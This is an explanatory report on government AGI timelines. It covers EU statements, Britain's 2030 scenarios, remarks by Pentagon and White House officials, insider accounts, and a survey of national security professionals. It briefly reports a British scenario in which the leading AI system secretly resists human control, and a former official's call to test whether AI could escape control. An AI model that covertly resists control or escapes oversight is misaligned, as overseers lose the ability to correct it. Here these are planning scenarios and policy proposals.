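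They had a weaker case that the forecast itself was wrong. People with a financial interest can still be right, and the heads of AI companies see new models before anyone else. The letter faulted the executives' remarks for lacking "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast about a new technology. Events in 2026 also supported von der Leyen's forecast. By June, British government scientists had written that AI already surpassed experts in certain domains, and in September GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a test built around unfamiliar environments. If "approach human reasoning" means what it appears to mean, her date was about right. The Commission's method was still poor, because it would have led her to repeat the executives' date even if they had been badly wrong. Her statement therefore adds almost no evidence to the executives' own forecasts.

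The disclosure also has some bearing on whether governments know more than they admit. The sources for "Now we expect" turned out to be remarks by company executives, although the phrase could suggest a private government assessment. The Commission could have left a secret forecast out of its reply if it had one, and the request covered only one line of one speech. Still, this is a rare case in which someone traced an official date to its source, and they found no inside knowledge.

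### Other European statements

In its AI Continent plan, quoted by Shrishak and Birhane, the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan has more official standing than the speech, because a published plan commits an institution in a way that a leader's remark does not. But the prediction would be hard to prove wrong, because it gives no year and almost any improvement in AI could count as a step towards AGI.

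Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital affairs, went further than von der Leyen in a 2025 speech on European control over digital technology, saying that machines now surpass people in "what previously made us unique: our intelligence". That would mean AGI has already arrived, though he didn't say which kinds of intelligence he meant. According to Shrishak and Birhane, he offered no evidence and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

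In September 2026 von der Leyen used her annual State of the Union speech to argue for a measured pace in frontier AI because of its power to disrupt, and promised closer work on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that the EU will also bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities can help them slow down. This is a step from planning for AI's effects towards controlling its developers, although companies' participation is so far voluntary.

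That same month, leading AI executives had called for slower development, so von der Leyen was again close to the companies' position. Their message is harder to dismiss as marketing this time, because a slowdown could cost them money. But a slowdown agreed among today's leading companies could also protect them from newer rivals.

### How Britain built its scenarios for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, is the fullest official discussion of when human-level AI might arrive. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government on science, produced it with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. Thirteen parts of government, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops for the report.

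The method dates from 2023, when the office made its first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts. It had four steps:

1. The team chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: what AI can do, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and relations between countries.
2. For each factor, the team described two plausible extremes for 2030.
3. Two extremes for each of five factors give 2^5, or 32, combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense together. This left 13.
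4. Experts voted for the five that they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote each one up as a story.

For the 2026 edition, the office kept this general method but rewrote the stories and the evidence. It made job losses and the use of AI separate factors, bringing the total to six, and scored each factor from 1 to 5. It also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks with opportunities. All five scenarios leave out any response by the British government so that officials can use them to test policies.

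| Scenario | What AI can do | Progress compared with current trends | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Still weaker than people at key mental tasks in 2030 | Slower | 1 |
| Open Frontier | Still weaker than people at key mental tasks in 2030 | Slower | 1 |
| Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030 | Same | 3 |
| Transformation Economy | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks from 2029 | Same | 3 |
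| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Faster | 5 |

The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance "across most cognitive tasks", and the last three scenarios meet that definition. Only Take-Off meets a stricter definition that requires AGI to match experts at nearly all cognitive work.

### Why three scenarios out of five is not 60 per cent

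The Government Office for Science did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, as it had put estimates of likelihood outside the project's scope. It called the scenarios tools and "not predictions", and stated at the top that they are not government policy. Human-level AI appears in three of the five scenarios, but this does not mean that the government thinks it is 60 per cent likely by 2030.

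But the experts voted for variety and usefulness, so the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is. Mengesha and colleagues give an American example of a lopsided list. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government once used to prepare for emergencies, 12 concerned terrorism.

The British scenarios do contain a more limited forecast. The office sorted them by whether progress slows, continues or speeds up compared with current trends, and put AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks under "continued". So if AI keeps improving at about its present rate, it will meet the office's own definition of AGI in 2030 at the latest. The office did not estimate how likely the present rate is to last. It wrote that AGI could come well after 2030 if today's methods have fundamental limits, or before 2030 if those methods can be scaled up quickly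 enough.

In one place, the office did say that systems close to human level are "likely" to emerge within the next few years in "certain key strategic domains", ahead of others. But it advised officials to "not over-fixate" on AGI as a threshold, because AGI has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before it arrives. That helps explain why a government might prepare seriously for AGI without ever publishing a date.

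Judging by the figures behind the scenarios, even "continued" progress may be a cautious label, at least for software. The office cites METR, a research group that measures the length of programming task AI can complete on its own about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months, whereas elsewhere the office gives a doubling time of about seven months.

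In both "continued" scenarios, AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, just under four doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach that length in the spring of 2028 if the length doubled every seven months, or around the start of 2027 if it doubled every three. The office warned against reading the scenarios as an extension of any one benchmark, and much office work is messier than programming, so a later date for cognitive work in general is defensible. But the gap between 2027 and 2030 shows that deciding what "current trends" imply took a lot of judgement.

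### How a ministry turned scenarios into an assumption

The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It dropped the two slow ones, kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated high AI capability as a "baseline assumption". It reasoned that the important question for health and care is how Britain uses and governs advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. Its staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to test whether the resulting health system scenarios were believable.

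This is some of the clearest evidence that part of a government is planning as though human-level AI will arrive by about 2030. The planning is for the effects of such AI, and the government described it in the same published report as the scenarios. It is weaker evidence of what the department believes, because a health ministry learns more from studying a scenario that would strain it than from one where little changes.

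Officials also don't have to choose a scenario before they act. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own library of AI crises with the five British scenarios. In a first assessment, every crisis fitted at least two scenarios, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A ministry that could respond to those crises would be better prepared in several of the scenarios, whenever AGI arrived.

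Take-Off is the scenario that headline writers could most easily misuse. In it, the American government and the leading AI companies control the best systems through a partnership, China has nationalised its AI industry, and the leading AI system secretly resists human control. A headline such as "Whitehall warns of rogue superhuman AI by 2029" would be based on a real document and a real year, but it would make the same mistake as the invented Pentagon story.

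### The Pentagon official who dismissed the warnings

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, warned in a series of posts that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that systems able to "hack anything" would exist soon. The posts drew more than 150 million views. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, responded at a defence industry conference on 10 September.

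Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes Michael as saying it is easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the end of humanity. He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with the government could reduce the dangers.

His answer addressed how dangerous advanced AI would be but did not say when it would arrive. An official could expect superhuman AI in 2028 and still trust companies and governments to handle it. The speech is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon thinks AGI is far off, although it counts against the idea that its leaders are privately alarmed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint about "alarmism" the following month is likewise not evidence that he thinks AGI is far off.

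Michael also had reasons to play down a warning from a former Anthropic employee. He leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, and had helped lead the talks with Anthropic that collapsed earlier in the year. The company was challenging its label as a supply-chain risk in two federal courts. At the same conference, he told reporters that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would finish that month.

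Michael's views also matter because, as under secretary for research, he has a seat on the Pentagon's AI futures committee. If the committee is at work, he should be helping to write its January 2027 report, which could contain a date.

### The dates compared

The list of statements is short. The last column grades each one by how firmly a government stands behind it, using the earlier ranking, in which 1 is a forecast that a government body has adopted and 3 is a remark by a serving official.

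| Who | When | Date given | Stated basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Continent plan | 2025 | No year; a leap "towards" AGI with the next generation of models | None in the quoted passage | 1 for standing, but without a date |
| Von der Leyen | May 2025 | 2026, for AI approaching human reasoning | None in the speech; executives' statements, disclosed later | 3 |
| Karsten Wildberger, German minister | 2025 | Already, for machines surpassing human intelligence | None, according to critics | 3 |
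| Jim Banks, US senator | March 2026 | None; "we do not know" how fast progress will be | The range of expert opinion | 3 |
| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | By 2030, or from 2029, in three of five scenarios | Research, workshops and outside reviewers | 2 |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon | September 2026 | None | None needed | 3 |

The two European politicians who put a date on human-like machines both relied on company executives, von der Leyen through her sources and Wildberger through his praise of Huang. Two cases are too few to show that officials in general copy the industry, but they are reason enough to ask where a minister's date came from and whether any public body checked it. In the EU, an outside group learned where the date came from by filing a request, although it took a long time.

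British officials seem to have relied less on the companies. Much of their evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR and Epoch AI, research groups that don't develop AI, and the AI Security Institute tests models itself. Only two of the 16 outside experts whom the Government Office for Science thanked work for companies that develop AI: Francesca Rossi of IBM and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

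Legg's own forecast is considerably earlier than the British scenarios, in which human-level AI arrives in 2029 at the earliest. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over half, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg, an adviser to the office, gave this forecast five months after it published the scenarios, which were meant to stretch officials' thinking. The word "minimal" suggests a lower bar than that of Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts, but it may be close to the average-person standard of the two middle scenarios.

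Huang said in September that AGI was already here, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said much the same. In November Croxton reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. The dates discussed by company leaders and outside experts thus ranged from "now" to 2028, while the earliest date in the most detailed government document was 2029.

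That gap is some evidence that British officials do more than repeat what companies tell them, though it may also come from timing. The office published in June, before GPT-6 Astra, and a report that passes through 13 parts of government and a panel of reviewers will always be somewhat behind a field that moves this fast. Officials who waited for such reports would learn of rapid progress late, but without them they would have little to rely on besides what the companies say.

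### Whether any government has adopted a date

No government is known to have published its own forecast of the year AGI will arrive. The American laws and presidential orders contain no such year, and China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is an industrial target, not a forecast of AGI. Former officials have named years, and the median answer in a survey of US national security professionals was 2032, but those are personal opinions.

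There are nearly 200 governments, so a finance ministry or military staff college somewhere could have forecast a year for AGI in a report that few people outside the country read. It would be more surprising if the United States, China, the United Kingdom or the European Union had openly adopted a forecast that was overlooked, because so many people search their documents for one.

The European and British texts come closest to an official timeline. The Commission's plan is an institutional document, but it gives no year. Von der Leyen gave a year, but offered no Commission analysis to support it. The British scenarios include years and analysis, but the office deliberately left out how likely any of them is. If it had written that current trends would probably continue to 2030, Britain would have an official timeline, at least for AGI as the office's glossary defines it.

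We can infer little about what officials privately expect from the lack of a date. A government that published a year would have to explain why its budgets, schools and armed forces were not ready for AGI, and would be embarrassed if the year passed uneventfully. Scenarios let ministries do most of the same planning without either risk. A government might well publish something very like *AI Scenarios 2030* whether it was convinced AGI would arrive in 2029 or had no idea when it would arrive.

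## What former officials and other insiders say

The best insider evidence that a government has quietly prepared for AGI comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In August 2025 he disclosed that he had started a classified planning process in 2022 for AGI's possible arrival. He did not say that the government expected AGI by any date, and he is the only source for the two published interviews about the process. Other insiders gave firmer timelines, but much of their information about timing came from the companies that build AI.

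Insider accounts need closer questioning than most evidence because readers can rarely check them against a document. Four questions help:

1. What access did the person have? Someone who attended a meeting is a better witness to it than a colleague who heard about it later.
2. Are they reporting a document or an impression? Someone may later be able to check "I saw the plan", but nobody can check "people there were worried".
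3. What do they gain if people believe them? It may be money, influence, or a better reputation for policies they once ran. An account that embarrasses the person giving it deserves extra credit.
4. Who has confirmed it? A second person from the same meeting counts, but a second article that interviews the same person doesn't.

### Buchanan's forecast and Klein's

Ben Buchanan contacted Ezra Klein after leaving the White House. Many former Biden officials were calling Klein to describe their achievements, but Buchanan seemed to want to warn people. In their March 2025 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan's claims were narrower than Klein's and much narrower than the headline.

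| | Headline | Klein | Buchanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who expects it | "The government" | People in AI companies and government, and Klein himself | Buchanan, speaking for himself |
| What is coming | AGI | AI that does almost anything a person can do at a computer, better than most people | "Extraordinarily capable" systems, something like AGI |
| When | No date | Two to three years | Quite likely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, though perhaps not AGI in full |
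| How ready the country is | Not mentioned | Not prepared | His team had laid a foundation for its successors |

Buchanan's remarks about timing are not quite consistent. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit the systems of the next couple of years. Moments later he defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, and doubted we would "quite see that" within about four years. He probably meant that AI would come close enough for people to use the term, but would still fail at some things.

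He had excellent access, having worked on AI policy in the White House, much of the time in a secure room where he couldn't take his phone. But he was reporting an impression, based on "trend lines that looked very clear", and he mentioned no government forecast, classified or otherwise. Klein pointed out that no AI company was paying him. He had a record to defend, though, including limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and those limits look wiser if AGI is near.

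Klein told his listeners that "person after person, independent of each other" had given him the same forecast, but these people were less independent than he suggested. Later in the interview, Buchanan recalled that AI companies had made few specific requests of the White House, apart from more electricity, and had mostly warned that something very powerful was "coming much sooner than you think". Officials who then told Klein that AGI was near may have reached that view themselves, but they had also heard it from the companies.

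### What Buchanan's team did to prepare

Almost all the preparation that Buchanan described was already public. The White House limited chip exports from October 2022 and held talks on AI safety with Chinese officials in Geneva. It set up the AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In its last days, the administration issued an order to speed up construction of power plants and data centres. Buchanan also mentioned some little-noticed monitoring of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which his colleagues had followed since about November 2023, more than a year before its R1 model made it famous.

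The nearest thing to regulation was a rule that leading companies must share their safety test results with the government. Buchanan said the companies hadn't known it was coming and not all of them were pleased. Some chief executives estimated that complying took one employee one day.

Klein repeatedly asked what the White House had planned for workers if AI replaced many of them, and Buchanan described little concrete planning. He said his colleagues had consulted economists in 2023 and 2024, but that the work had been "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". He said they expected the problem to arrive after Biden's term, and that any serious response needed Congress, which was not going to act. Klein asked whether they had at least asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a brief of options. Buchanan said they had not, partly because the government was still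 working out its rules for using AI.

This admission is more credible than most of the interview because it embarrassed Buchanan. He was there to warn that something like AGI was close, and a record of thorough planning would have reflected better on him.

### Whether officials who believed this would have done more

Many listeners found the interview contradictory. They thought officials who really expected the most transformative technology in history within a few years would have done more than ask for test results. One reader in the LessWrong thread *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* concluded that "the government hasn't a clue". The reader argued that a government that believed the companies would immediately nationalise AGI development or ban it, because the companies openly say they will upend the balance of power. In the reader's view, even a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence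 by 2028 would justify drastic action.

Buchanan answered that officials can see something coming without knowing what to do about it. He said it was consistent to "draw the lines on the graph" and expect powerful AI soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027. Marcus praised this as humility about the forecast itself. Klein then wrote to Marcus, suggesting that Buchanan had been less certain about what to do than about timing. Klein's reading fits the conversation better, because Buchanan was answering his question about why nobody could name a policy.

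People asked to assume that AGI already exists are also unsure what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND set on the day after someone develops AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. So officials who agree about when AGI will arrive could still disagree about whether it is an emergency.

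The officials may also have been less sure than Klein. Sullivan treated near-term AGI as a real possibility, not a certainty. Someone who puts the chance at one in five may want war games and chip controls but not nationalisation. The reader on LessWrong would answer that a one-in-five chance is enough to justify a stronger response. That is a reasonable view of what officials should have done, but governments often neglect risks they admit are serious, so a weak response doesn't show that officials doubted the risk.

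Buchanan had a weaker answer on jobs. Klein wanted ideas ready in case the disruption was severe, and Buchanan shared his dissatisfaction with the usual ones. Buchanan doubted that retraining was the solution, and responded to universal basic income by saying that people need something meaningful to do each day. The White House could have developed better options without waiting for Congress or a firm date for AGI, so if it had been confident that AGI would arrive by 2028, it would probably have treated the problem more urgently than Buchanan described. This is only modest evidence of what officials believed, because other parts of the government may have done work on jobs that he didn't mention.

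### Sullivan's warnings and his classified exercise

Sullivan gave two public warnings about AI in his last week in office. On 13 January 2025 a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to American security. The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) reports that he chose the "breathtaking speed" at which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia. Days later he told Axios by phone that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed, according to its *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

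The article is much more dramatic than Sullivan's quoted words. The reporters supplied the phrase "God-like powers" and the comparison that makes the Manhattan Project look tiny. Sullivan said he was not "an AI doomer", and the article gives no date for AGI. The reporters also write that, in private, Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China and treated other worries about AI as secondary. If that is right, rivalry with China could explain most of what the administration did about AI, whether or not officials believed AGI was near.

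About six months later, Sullivan said on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, that transformative AI might come within a couple of years and that policy had to allow for that. Asked in effect whether it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, he said no, because very able people disagreed. While in office he had met the heads of all the leading AI companies, as well as sceptical technologists, investors and academics. His forecast is more cautious than one taken from the companies alone, and more useful because he had also looked for contrary views.

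Sullivan's most important disclosure is in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, from August 2025. In 2022 he brought officials together in the White House Situation Room to plan for the possibility that AGI would arrive. They came from the departments of defence, state, energy and commerce, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They played the roles of the United States and China to see how a race might develop under different conditions. The details and results remain classified.

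If Sullivan's account is accurate, the US government was quietly preparing for AGI by 2022, at least by planning for its effects. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year, so the work may well have begun before most people had heard of such systems. But these were planning scenarios, which don't suggest that officials expected AGI soon.

Sullivan set up the exercise, so no one had better access to it, but he could offer no document. He also benefits from being believed, because the story makes him look far-sighted. But he named six participating offices, and presumably dozens of people could contradict him if he had invented it. Neither published interview quotes another participant. Sullivan discussed the exercise again in January 2026 in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, but the interviewer had learned of it from Time,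 so the second interview isn't independent confirmation. The Verge also gave AGI a smaller role, describing an exercise about an AI arms race in which AGI was one possible outcome, alongside trade wars and real wars.

Sullivan added that every scenario had assumed the United States would keep its limits on chip exports. President Trump later let Nvidia sell China its second most powerful chip, the H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent. Sullivan conceded that the assumption may have been "a failure of imagination on my part".

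The exercise also shows that an official's silence about preparations is weak evidence that none took place. Buchanan worked on AI in the same White House and spent an hour telling Klein how it had prepared, but he never mentioned the Situation Room meetings. He may have taken no part in them or been unable to discuss them. Participants in the September 2025 Capitol roundtable still thought the government lacked robust contingency plans. They could have been right even if the exercise happened as Sullivan described, because a game about how a race might go doesn't establish which agency would do what in a crisis.

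### Ball on the Trump White House

In March 2025 Klein said that people in and around the second Trump administration had linked AI to DOGE, Elon Musk's campaign to cut the federal government. They thought stripping down agencies would make room for AI, whether or not anyone intended this. Buchanan did not believe that making room for AI was the motive, and couldn't see how starting with USAID, the foreign aid agency, would lead to better AI policy. Klein did not name his contacts, and they attributed a purpose to the cuts after the cuts had begun, so their view is poor evidence that DOGE was a disguised preparation for AGI.

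Dean Ball is a much better source. He spent four months in the White House as a senior adviser on AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, and was the main staff writer of that plan. When he left in August 2025, he told Time that there was "a lot of skepticism" in the administration about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems in an ever faster cycle. He thought most of his colleagues considered the idea overblown.

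Time then described the administration as sceptical of AGI, a stronger claim than Ball had made. An official could doubt that AI will suddenly accelerate its own development and still expect companies to reach AGI through steady work a few years later. The Action Plan fits either view, since it doesn't mention AGI.

Ball was reporting his impression of his colleagues' opinions, and one adviser can't have known what everyone in the administration thought. But he had little obvious reason to make them seem more sceptical than they were, and he has since been willing to criticise them. The Ezra Klein Show's *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* describes him as furious about how the administration treated Anthropic. Public remarks by his former colleagues partly support his account. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, complained of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael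 Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, complained of an "atmosphere of fear" in international talks. But both men were dismissing the dangers of AI, which people can do while expecting rapid progress.

Ball is a good witness to White House opinion in mid-2025, but a poor one for the period since, when models improved a great deal and policy changed with them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration later revived government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump officials had mocked. Trump signed the order for voluntary early access in June 2026, ten months after Ball left.

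### Beall's three years

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued in a May 2025 talk on AGI in Washington that the United States had "perhaps" three years, or 1,000 days, before it faced an irreversible choice (Beall, 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). He was estimating the time left to act, which would run out in the first half of 2028. That isn't quite a forecast that AGI would arrive then, and the estimate was his own, not the Pentagon's.

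He acknowledged that the estimate rested on the assessment of "the very people who are building these systems", not on technical certainty. Some of them were buying remote bunkers, which he took as a sign of their sincerity. The Pentagon experience he mentioned was from January 2018, when he and other defence leaders noticed a book about machine learning on President Xi Jinping's shelf during a televised speech. They took it as a clear sign of what was at stake with China. His Pentagon career therefore adds little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

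Beall thought many people in Washington were unaware that AGI might come soon, or discounted the possibility. He partly blamed AI researchers who had avoided officials for fear of speeding up the race. Many of the people he had talked to in Congress, industry and both administrations were "throwing their hands up" and saying that nobody could stop it. Some of the officials who did expect AGI had apparently decided there was no point in preparing, which is almost the opposite of the popular claim.

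Beall's recommendations also suggest that he knew of no such preparations at the Pentagon. He called for classified tests of whether AI could escape control, early warning of foreign AGI programmes, plans for responding to them, and options for nationalising AGI development in an emergency. He would have had little reason to ask for all this in public if he knew the Pentagon already had it. But he was campaigning for more action, which gave him a reason to describe Washington as unprepared, and he may not have known what his former department had done since he left.

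### Andreessen's account of a plan to control AI

Marc Andreessen, an investor in technology start-ups, made the more serious accusation that the Biden White House planned to restrict AI to a few companies under government control. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior officials in May 2024. That December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings were "absolutely horrifying". TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that officials told him flatly not to back AI start-ups. He came away believing that they wanted only a couple of cooperative companies to thrive.

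Andreessen gave more detail in another account, which Mind Matters quotes. He said officials had described an agenda for Biden's second term in which two or three large companies would control AI and the government would control those companies. There would be no start-ups, and people could no longer write AI code and release it freely online. He said he had asked how anyone could ban "math and code on the internet". The two accounts agree well enough, but both come from Andreessen.

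Andreessen was in the room, which makes his account more credible, but he was recalling a conversation and has produced no document. He also had a great deal to gain. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* notes that he runs a firm that invests in start-ups, gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and was an early investor in the outlet, which Weiss ran. By January 2025 he was deeply involved in Trump's transition and AI policy.

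Three people who had dealt with the Biden administration gave different accounts:

- Buchanan had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about start-ups and competition. He did not directly deny the quoted words. He pointed instead to the administration's record, which included a section on competition in Biden's executive order on AI and instructions to buy AI from a wide range of suppliers.
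- Sullivan told Axios that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. Andreessen had urged him to think about the benefits of having the world use American AI, and Sullivan thought this a fair point. It may not have been the same meeting.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI had attended other meetings between the administration and AI companies. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, he rejected Andreessen's description.

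Altman also has a stake in his denial, because OpenAI would have been an obvious choice for one of the favoured companies. Some start-ups were already accusing it of wanting rules that would shut out rivals. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* describes an interview in which he answered that he wanted rules only for new and untested work at the frontier.

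The best documentary test of Andreessen's claim is a government report on "open-weight" AI models, which anyone can download freely, published in summer 2024. Buchanan recounts that it found no evidence yet that would justify restrictions and recommended further monitoring. If officials had decided by May 2024 to end the free release of AI, the report would have been a natural place to begin making the case. Andreessen could reply that the plan was for a second term, which never came, so his claim is almost impossible to disprove.

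Ball offers some support from the other side of politics. In The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), he said people sometimes exaggerate how much Biden's team regulated AI, but that it was clearly putting up "scaffolding" for a significant regime later. He was judging the team's public actions, not reporting from inside, and preparing to regulate AI is much less drastic than deciding to abolish start-ups.

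Perhaps an official predicted that training costs would leave only two or three companies at the frontier and that the government would have to regulate them, and Andreessen took this prediction for a plan. Buchanan made a similar point about costs to Klein, but said the administration had been pushing against the trend. Even if Andreessen's account is right, it is evidence that officials intended to control developers, and it includes no date for AGI.

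Andreessen's story has nonetheless persisted inside government. On 1 March 2026 Sacks, by then a White House official for over a year, drew attention to the investor's old interview and added that the Biden officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic, as MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) reports. He was using an unconfirmed memory of a meeting in his case against a rival company's supporters, without any new evidence for it. The Pentagon was then in open dispute with Anthropic and labelled it a supply-chain risk within days. If those officials did move, what they now say about the company deserves less weight, but their later jobs are not evidence of what anyone said in May 2024.

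### How many independent accounts there are

The accounts of when AGI might arrive draw on overlapping sources, so far fewer of them are independent than their number suggests. Klein relied on both AI companies and officials such as Buchanan. Buchanan relied on trends in AI progress and had also heard the companies' warnings. Beall relied on the people building AI. Only Sullivan described deliberately seeking out sceptics, and he came away the least certain.

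Whether the insiders reached their forecasts independently can make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance of AGI by 2029 at 20 per cent, and that a well-informed person is twice as likely to forecast AGI by then if it is coming as if it isn't. Four independent forecasts would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 and raise the estimate to 80 per cent. Four people repeating one forecast would only double the odds and raise it to 33 per cent. The insiders' forecasts justify an estimate somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure. Readers who have already taken account of what the companies say, and of how fast their models are improving, should change their estimate very little on hearing that a former official agrees.

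The accounts are more independent on what the government was doing, because each person was describing what he had seen. Buchanan and Sullivan both took near-term AGI seriously while in office, and neither thought the country was ready for it. Buchanan complained that AI was being developed outside government. He called it the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department had not funded, and said officials therefore understood it less and had less power to shape it. Sullivan made the same point to Axios.

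That complaint is good evidence against a secret American project to build AGI before January 2025. The two men would very likely have known about a large one. They could not have revealed it, but they could have avoided the subject. Instead, each told a journalist that the government had been left behind.

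## What a survey of US national security professionals found

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 national security professionals when they expected AGI. Their median best guess was 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035. The group is far larger than the few former officials who have spoken to journalists, but IST found its respondents mainly through its own contacts, and they gave personal opinions in confidence.

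### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that had helped to fund the Capitol roundtable on AGI. The project's aims include learning when policymakers expect AGI and how much risk they would accept for AGI's benefits, according to its web page, *AI Risk Barometer*.

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest other people. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed the survey, which had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. IST offered each of them $150. Sixteen answered in an interview, where people may be tempted to give more respectable answers.

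Of the 111 respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. About 45 had served in the Defense Department and about 20 in the intelligence agencies. The published figures combine serving and former officials, although only serving officials can know what their agencies are doing now. Bridget Williams, one of the authors, said at the launch that many respondents were still in government (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

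Ninety-three per cent of respondents had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their jobs. The results therefore describe people in and around government who follow AI, and may not apply to the typical general or diplomat.

### Three dates from each person

IST defined an "AGI-like" system as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", and an "ASI-like" system as one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The AGI definition is broad, but it doesn't specify which humans set the standard. It also treats autonomy separately, so a system that answered every question like an expert but couldn't run a project by itself might count.

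Each respondent gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that AGI would have arrived. For example, someone who answered 2028, 2032 and 2050 thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2032 but could easily take much longer. The researchers treated the 50 per cent year as each person's best guess.

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032. Sixty-three per cent gave 2032 or earlier, and 80 per cent gave 2035 or earlier. The last figure means that four in five respondents thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2035, not that they gave it an 80 per cent chance. The median year for 90 per cent confidence was 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey.

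Nineteen people put their three years in an impossible order, such as a 50 per cent year that came before the 10 per cent year. Two had reversed the list, and the researchers corrected it. For the other 17, they kept only the middle year. That was reasonable, but about one person in six made such a mistake, so the researchers may have misinterpreted some of the middle years too.

Respondents' median estimate for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, and 81 per cent expected that move within ten years of AGI. Twenty respondents said it would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't state whether the 2038 median includes those 20 or only the respondents who thought superintelligence would come.

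### How much the 80 per cent can tell us

If all 111 people answered the question about AGI, 80 per cent is about 89 people. Another 239 people received invitations but did not complete the survey, and nobody knows what they would have said. If none of them expected AGI by 2035, the share among everyone invited would be

89 ÷ 350 = 25 per cent.

If all of them did, it would be

(89 + 239) ÷ 350 = 94 per cent.

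Both extremes are very unlikely. If at least 87 of the 239 people who didn't take part (36 per cent) expect AGI by 2035, then so do most of the 350 invited. At least that many probably do, since IST chose whom to invite and presumably chose people with some interest in AI.

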